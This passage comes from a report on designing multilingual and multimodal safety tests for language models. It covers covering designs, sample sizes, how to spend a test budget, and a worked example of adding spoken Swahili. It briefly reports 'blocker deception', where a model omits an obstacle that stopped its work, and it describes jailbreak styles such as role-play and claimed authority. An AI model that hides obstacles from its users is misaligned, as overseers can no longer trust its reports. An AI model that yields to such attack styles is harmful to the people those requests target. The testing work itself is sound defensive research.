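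Newer OpenAI documents also report tests for failures that harmful requests would not reveal. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has sections on images, jailbreaks, users under 18 and "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle that stopped its work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has a section on blocker deception.

### Open-ended testing in the EU's code

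A fixed set of prompts can find only the failures its writers thought to look for, which is why emergent misalignment surprised most experts. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, therefore calls for open-ended testing as well. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code.

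The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Developers who sign the code agree to evaluate each such risk with up-to-date methods, in the media relevant to it, such as text or images. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing that aims to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties.

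The purpose of this testing is to understand systemic risks, so the requirement is narrower than a general duty to look for surprises. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their model poses others. Much of what the joint exercise and RedVox tested, such as plagiarism and stereotypes, would probably not count as a systemic risk. The measure also sets no minimum number of languages, so developers must decide whether to look for unexpected behaviour in languages other than English.

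## How should tests choose among pairings that training never included?

Ten languages, five types of harm, four styles of request and three media give 600 combinations. At 100 prompts each, testing them all means grading 60,000 answers. Safety training will have covered only some of the combinations, and forecasts are too unreliable for a developer to skip the rest. So the developer has to decide which combinations to test and how many prompts to use for each.

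### Covering every pair in 50 tests

Testers can save effort by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. A spoken role-play request about fraud in Swahili covers six pairs at once, including Swahili with fraud, Swahili with speech and fraud with role-play. Software engineers use the term "pairwise covering design" for a set of tests that includes every pair at least once. Here it needs at least 50 tests, because each test contains only one of the 10 × 5 = 50 pairs of language and harm.

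Fifty tests are also enough. Number the languages from 0 to 9 and the harms from 0 to 4, then run one test for each language *i* and harm *j*, choosing the other two conditions by

style = (i + j) mod 5

medium = (i + 2j) mod 5

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. The four styles have the numbers 0 to 3 and the three media 0 to 2. If a formula gives an unused number, the tester can pick any style or medium. These are the tests for the first two languages:

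| Harm | Swahili (language 0) | Hindi (language 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (0) | Plain request, text | Role-play, image |
| Fraud (1) | Role-play, speech | Claimed authority, any medium |
| Hacking (2) | Claimed authority, any medium | Several turns, text |
| Privacy (3) | Several turns, image | Any style, speech |
| Self-harm (4) | Any style, any medium | Plain request, any medium |

Among the 50, each language and each type of harm appears at least once with every style and every medium. Each style also appears at least once with every medium.

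*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that this works for ordinary software because most failures depend on very few conditions. In one NASA application, 67% of failures needed only one condition to trigger them, and 93% needed at most two. Designed tests also reach full coverage sooner than random ones. For ten settings with four values each, 151 designed tests can cover every three-way combination, while random selection needs more than 900.

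Pairwise designs can miss failures that need three conditions together. Kuhn and colleagues warn that such designs may miss 10–40% of bugs or more, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance. The 50 tests here include only 50 of the 200 combinations of language, harm and style. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 200 tests, which is a third of the full grid. The tester can do it in 200 by running every combination of language, harm and style once and setting the medium to (i + j + style) mod 4.

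In ordinary software, a faulty line of code usually fails whenever the right conditions occur. A language model may fail only some of the time, such as by answering one harmful request in 50 under the same conditions. Researchers have still found covering designs useful for models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the four options in multiple-choice questions. Six of the 24 possible orders were enough to put any three options in every relative order. For some questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in at least half of the reordered versions.

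*ASTRAL* (2025), a safety-testing tool, applies the idea to harmful requests, using a grid of harm types, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and suggests adding language to it. When Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, tested six models with requests that varied in eight features, such as harm type, politeness and misspellings, though, a design covering every four-way combination found only about as many failures as random choice. Their method, which repeatedly recombined the features of the most successful requests, found failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. On four of the six models, however, random choice and the covering design found a wider variety of failures. A covering design is therefore better for making sure that every pair is tested than for finding as many failures as possible.

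### How many prompts each combination needs

Running a test once for each combination says little about how often the model fails. If a model complies with a share *p* of harmful requests, the chance that *n* independent requests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
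|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. When a developer tests many combinations, some will also show no failures by luck. If the true rate were 3% in all 50 tests of the covering design, two or three of them would probably show no failures. To be 95% confident that all 50 rates are below 3%, a developer needs about 227 prompts without a failure in each test.

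The formula assumes independent prompts, so 100 rewordings of one request count for much less than 100 different requests. A developer should therefore use many different prompts to estimate the failure rate, but has to repeat prompts to find which ones can ever fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.50% of the time with five attempts per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five attempts estimated the overall rate well. But 16.0% of the prompts with no failures in five attempts had at least one in 150. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 3.8%.

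Even sorting prompts into those a model usually refuses and those it usually answers requires more than one answer per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Using three answers per prompt reduced this to 5%.

Results from related combinations can make an estimate more precise. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one type of harm in the MultiJail tests generally refuse the others, so a Swahili test on weapons carries some information about Swahili fraud. NIST applied statistical models that combine results in this way to 22 leading language models, and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. But it assumes that related combinations are alike, so it is poor at finding a combination that differs from the rest.

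### Where to spend a limited budget

Dividing test prompts among languages in proportion to their users gives a good estimate of how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but it leaves small languages almost untested. With a budget of 10,000 prompts, a language with 0.1% of users gets ten. If the model fails on 10% of prompts in that language, all ten will still succeed about a third of the time. *FailureScope* (2026) compares dividing tests in proportion to the size of each group of tasks with dividing them equally. Proportional division worked better with 25 tests or fewer, because equal division left too few tests per group to estimate anything. From 100 tests upward, equal division was slightly better because it didn't neglect small groups.

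Running more trials on tasks where a model is predicted to be weak can find many more failures than dividing trials equally among tasks. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline assistant on 70 tasks. They rated failures from 1 to 5 for severity, and a program chose each next task based on severity, the task's features and the results so far. With 50 trials, the program found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% when trials were divided equally. With 700 trials, the gap narrowed to 99.7% against 81%.

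This score counts every failed run, so the program gained by returning to tasks already known to be faulty. The score therefore overstates the program's advantage for a developer looking for new weaknesses. Broadwater and Broadwater counted each prompt only once and found a smaller benefit. They used the results of five attempts per prompt to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% with the highest predicted risk contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Picking the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well.

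Test prompts should be divided differently if the aim is to anticipate attackers. An attacker can translate a request by machine, as Yong and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4, so a language with few users may still attract attacks. This is a reason to give extra prompts to severe harms, languages the model understands well but in which it often fails to refuse harmful requests, and styles that already work as attacks in English. However, this approach requires the developer to guess what attackers will try.

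Testers should choose some combinations at random, because errors in a prediction can go undetected if that prediction alone determines what gets tested. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes simulations in which a program kept sampling the items with the most uncertain estimates. When its statistical model fitted the data, the program needed 81–88% fewer samples than sampling every item equally to reach the same accuracy. When the model fitted badly, the estimates became overconfident, and their 90% intervals contained the true value only 13–23% of the time.

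Suppose a forecast labels 500 of the 600 combinations as low-risk, but 25 of those 500 have serious weaknesses. If each test is long enough to reveal a serious weakness, testing 60 of the 500 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would give the developer reason to stop relying on the forecast, though it wouldn't locate the other weak combinations.

None of these experiments compared languages, so they can't show how to divide prompts among multilingual tests. With 10,000 prompts, one reasonable plan would use half for the 50-test covering design, at 100 prompts per test. Most of the rest could test predicted weaknesses and likely attacks, with perhaps 1,000 prompts for random checks.

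### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief published in July, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. It proposes three tiers of languages:

- High-priority languages would get full evaluation. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, presence of hostile groups, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families.
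- Additional languages would get a basic evaluation.
- Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and targeted research.

Jailbreak tests should include more languages than this, according to the brief, because attackers can use a language that few ordinary users choose.

The Forum also recommends testing language together with cultural context and with fluency or technical expertise. A fluent chemist who refers to local suppliers may get a different answer from a beginner using a translated prompt. Adding two factors with five values each, such as cultural setting and the speaker's expertise, would raise the number of combinations from 600 to 15,000. The covering design can still fit both into the same 50 tests by using the formulas (i + 3j) mod 5 and (i + 4j) mod 5 to assign their values. Finding testers is harder, since the Forum says that people who design and grade these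 tests need both native fluency and expertise in the subject.

Another recommendation is to test the model separately from the finished product, which usually includes filters. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in some language and a filter misses 5%. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the model complies with every request the filter misses, the figure is 5%. Testing only the product would show the overall failure rate but not which part needs repair, and testing only the parts wouldn't show how often both fail on the same request.

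The brief recommends that developers validate AI graders in each language and report results by language, harm and method of attack. But it doesn't list which languages belong in each tier, set a minimum number of prompts or give a failure rate that should delay a release. Members of the group that published it would have to pay to meet such requirements, which may be one reason it leaves them out. The brief also cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can be worse outside English, but it doesn't mention that they found many models least safe in English, so English still belongs in the top tier.

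### Leaving pairings out on purpose

Developers can measure transfer directly by withholding some pairings from safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests using examples in 44 languages, then tested them in those languages and 16 others. After training, the models complied with harmful requests at most 1.2 percentage points more often in the untrained languages than in the trained ones. This is good evidence that the models had learned to refuse such requests in general and not just language by language.

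However, the result compares group averages, so a 1.2-point gap could come from all 16 languages being slightly worse or from one being 19 points worse. The models had also probably seen text in many of the 16 languages during pretraining. And success with one model doesn't guarantee success with another, as Miao and colleagues found with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

A developer could make the experiment more informative by withholding pairings instead of whole languages. Training might include Hindi requests about fraud and Swahili requests about hacking, but no Hindi requests about hacking or Swahili requests about fraud. The developer should pick the withheld pairings at random, so that they aren't just the ones that were hard to collect. Before testing, the developer would write down a forecast with a range, such as "2% compliance, and almost certainly below 5%". Comparing the model with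 a second copy, trained on the same number of examples but with those pairings included, would show how much leaving them out mattered.

If the measured rates often fall outside the stated ranges, the developer should rely more on testing and less on prediction. Once the developer trains on a failed pairing, that pairing no longer measures transfer, so testing the next model requires a new set of pairings. The released model can still be trained on every pairing, because the experiment only requires withholding pairings from separate copies.

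### What internal measurements can add

Measuring a model's activations takes less work than grading its answers, because the developer only has to run each prompt through the model and doesn't need a judge. For example, a developer could measure how strongly harmful requests in each pairing activate the refusal direction, then first test the pairings where that activation is weakest.

*RACC* (2026) uses a model's activations to evaluate a set of test prompts. It extracts safety-related concepts from the model's representations, then counts the concepts and combinations of concepts that the prompts trigger. This could reveal that a thousand differently worded prompts all trigger the same few concepts.

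However, such a count describes the prompts, not the model's answers. If a model fails to recognise a harmful request in Tajik, the request may trigger none of the safety concepts. A developer who discards prompts that add no coverage could therefore discard the prompt that exposes the failure.

The refusal signal can also be misleading. Neither how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless requests nor how far fine-tuning moves its refusal direction reliably predicts compliance. It makes sense to test combinations with weak internal signals early, without skipping those with strong ones. Outside testers usually can't make these measurements on commercial models.

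### An example: adding spoken Swahili

Suppose a developer plans to add spoken Swahili to an assistant that already accepts written Swahili and spoken English. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer lists what safety training covered. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a measure of the gaps, the share of combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, uses differences of this kind to predict how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. Here the training included refusals for English text, English speech and Swahili text, but none for Swahili speech. One of the four combinations is missing, so the score is 0.25. With five harms and four styles, Swahili speech contains 20 untested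 combinations.

**Forecast.** The assistant complies with 0.2% of harmful requests in written English, 0.6% in written Swahili and 0.4% in spoken English. If language and medium don't interact, the odds of compliance in spoken Swahili should be

odds(Swahili text) × odds(English speech) / odds(English text)

which gives a rate of about 1.2%. An interaction as large as the factor of 1.9 that Savoldi and colleagues measured for Spanish speech would raise the forecast to about 2.2%. The developer records a range of 1.2% to 2.2%.

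Before recruiting speakers, the team runs a cheap check with written prompts that replace some words with others that sound alike. Sorokin and colleagues used such substitutions to imitate speech recognition errors, though the substitutions can't reproduce an accent or a noisy room. Native speakers then record 300 requests about weapons (75 in each style) and 30 for each of the other 16 combinations, 780 in total. Each speaker records requests from many combinations, so that one person's voice doesn't distort the result for any one combination. The team also tests harmless spoken requests to check that the assistant doesn't refuse everything.

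The team sets its release rule before seeing any results. It will delay the release if the model gives any useful answer about weapons, or if the model complies with four or more of the 30 requests in any other combination. If the model's true compliance rate for a combination were 2%, it would comply with four or more requests only about 0.3% of the time.

The model complies with none of the weapons requests, so its true rate on them is probably below 1%. It complies with 20 of the other 480 requests. The overall rate is 20 out of 780, or 2.6%, which is close to the forecast. But 15 of the 20 failures come from the 30 role-play requests about privacy, where the true rate could plausibly be between 31% and 69%. The rule therefore delays the release, even though the average looks acceptable.

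The team looks for the cause by trying the same 30 requests in written Swahili and in spoken English. The model complies with at most one of the 30 in each case. It also refuses plain spoken Swahili requests about privacy. The failure therefore depends on the combination of language, medium and style. The team would have missed it with the 50-test design shown earlier, because the only Swahili privacy test in that design uses an image and several turns.

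The team sends the 780 recordings to the model without its filter. When the team sends the 15 successful requests through the finished product, the filter stops only one, so both the model and the filter need work. The team also counts confused answers separately from refusals, a distinction that *AfriGuard* (2026) draws for African languages. To check the confused answers, the team gives the model accurate transcripts of the requests that produced them. If the model then complies, better speech recognition would make it less safe.

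The developer keeps written Swahili available and holds back speech. It trains the model on spoken role-play requests, improves the filter, and tests the repaired combination with 100 new recordings. If none succeeds, the failure rate is probably below 3%. The developer also retests the other spoken Swahili combinations and a random sample from other languages and media, because the new training may have changed the model's behaviour there. If the model passes those tests too, the developer can release the feature.

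### Cost, graders and endless combinations

The most obvious objection is cost, because recordings by native speakers are expensive and a small company may not be able to afford 780 of them for each new language. The inventory limits new tests to what has changed, which in the example was 20 combinations instead of 600. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers work with government AI institutes, which can bring together native speakers with the right expertise. A company that still can't afford the tests can release the feature in fewer languages.

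Another objection is that more tests mean more work for unreliable graders. Better grading methods only partly solve this. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) trained AI graders with English labels to judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, then used them in eight other languages. With a large Qwen model, the trained graders averaged 74.9% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for simply asking the model. In Burmese, though, simply asking was more accurate (70.2% versus 67.7%).

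People therefore need to check a random sample of the grader's verdicts in each language. Suppose a grader marks 1,900 of 2,000 answers safe, and native speakers find that four of 100 randomly chosen "safe" answers are harmful. The grader has probably missed about 76 harmful answers. If the 100 answers it marked unsafe really are harmful, the failure rate is about 8.8%, not the 5% implied by the grader's verdicts. The reviewers also need precise criteria. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early account of the ten-language joint exercise, reports that reviewers could disagree even within one language and calls for more detailed grading rules.

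The last objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test. Random sampling partly solves this because its precision barely depends on the total number of combinations. If 100 randomly chosen combinations all pass a thorough test, then at 95% confidence no more than about 3% of all combinations would fail it, though that could still be nearly 12,000.
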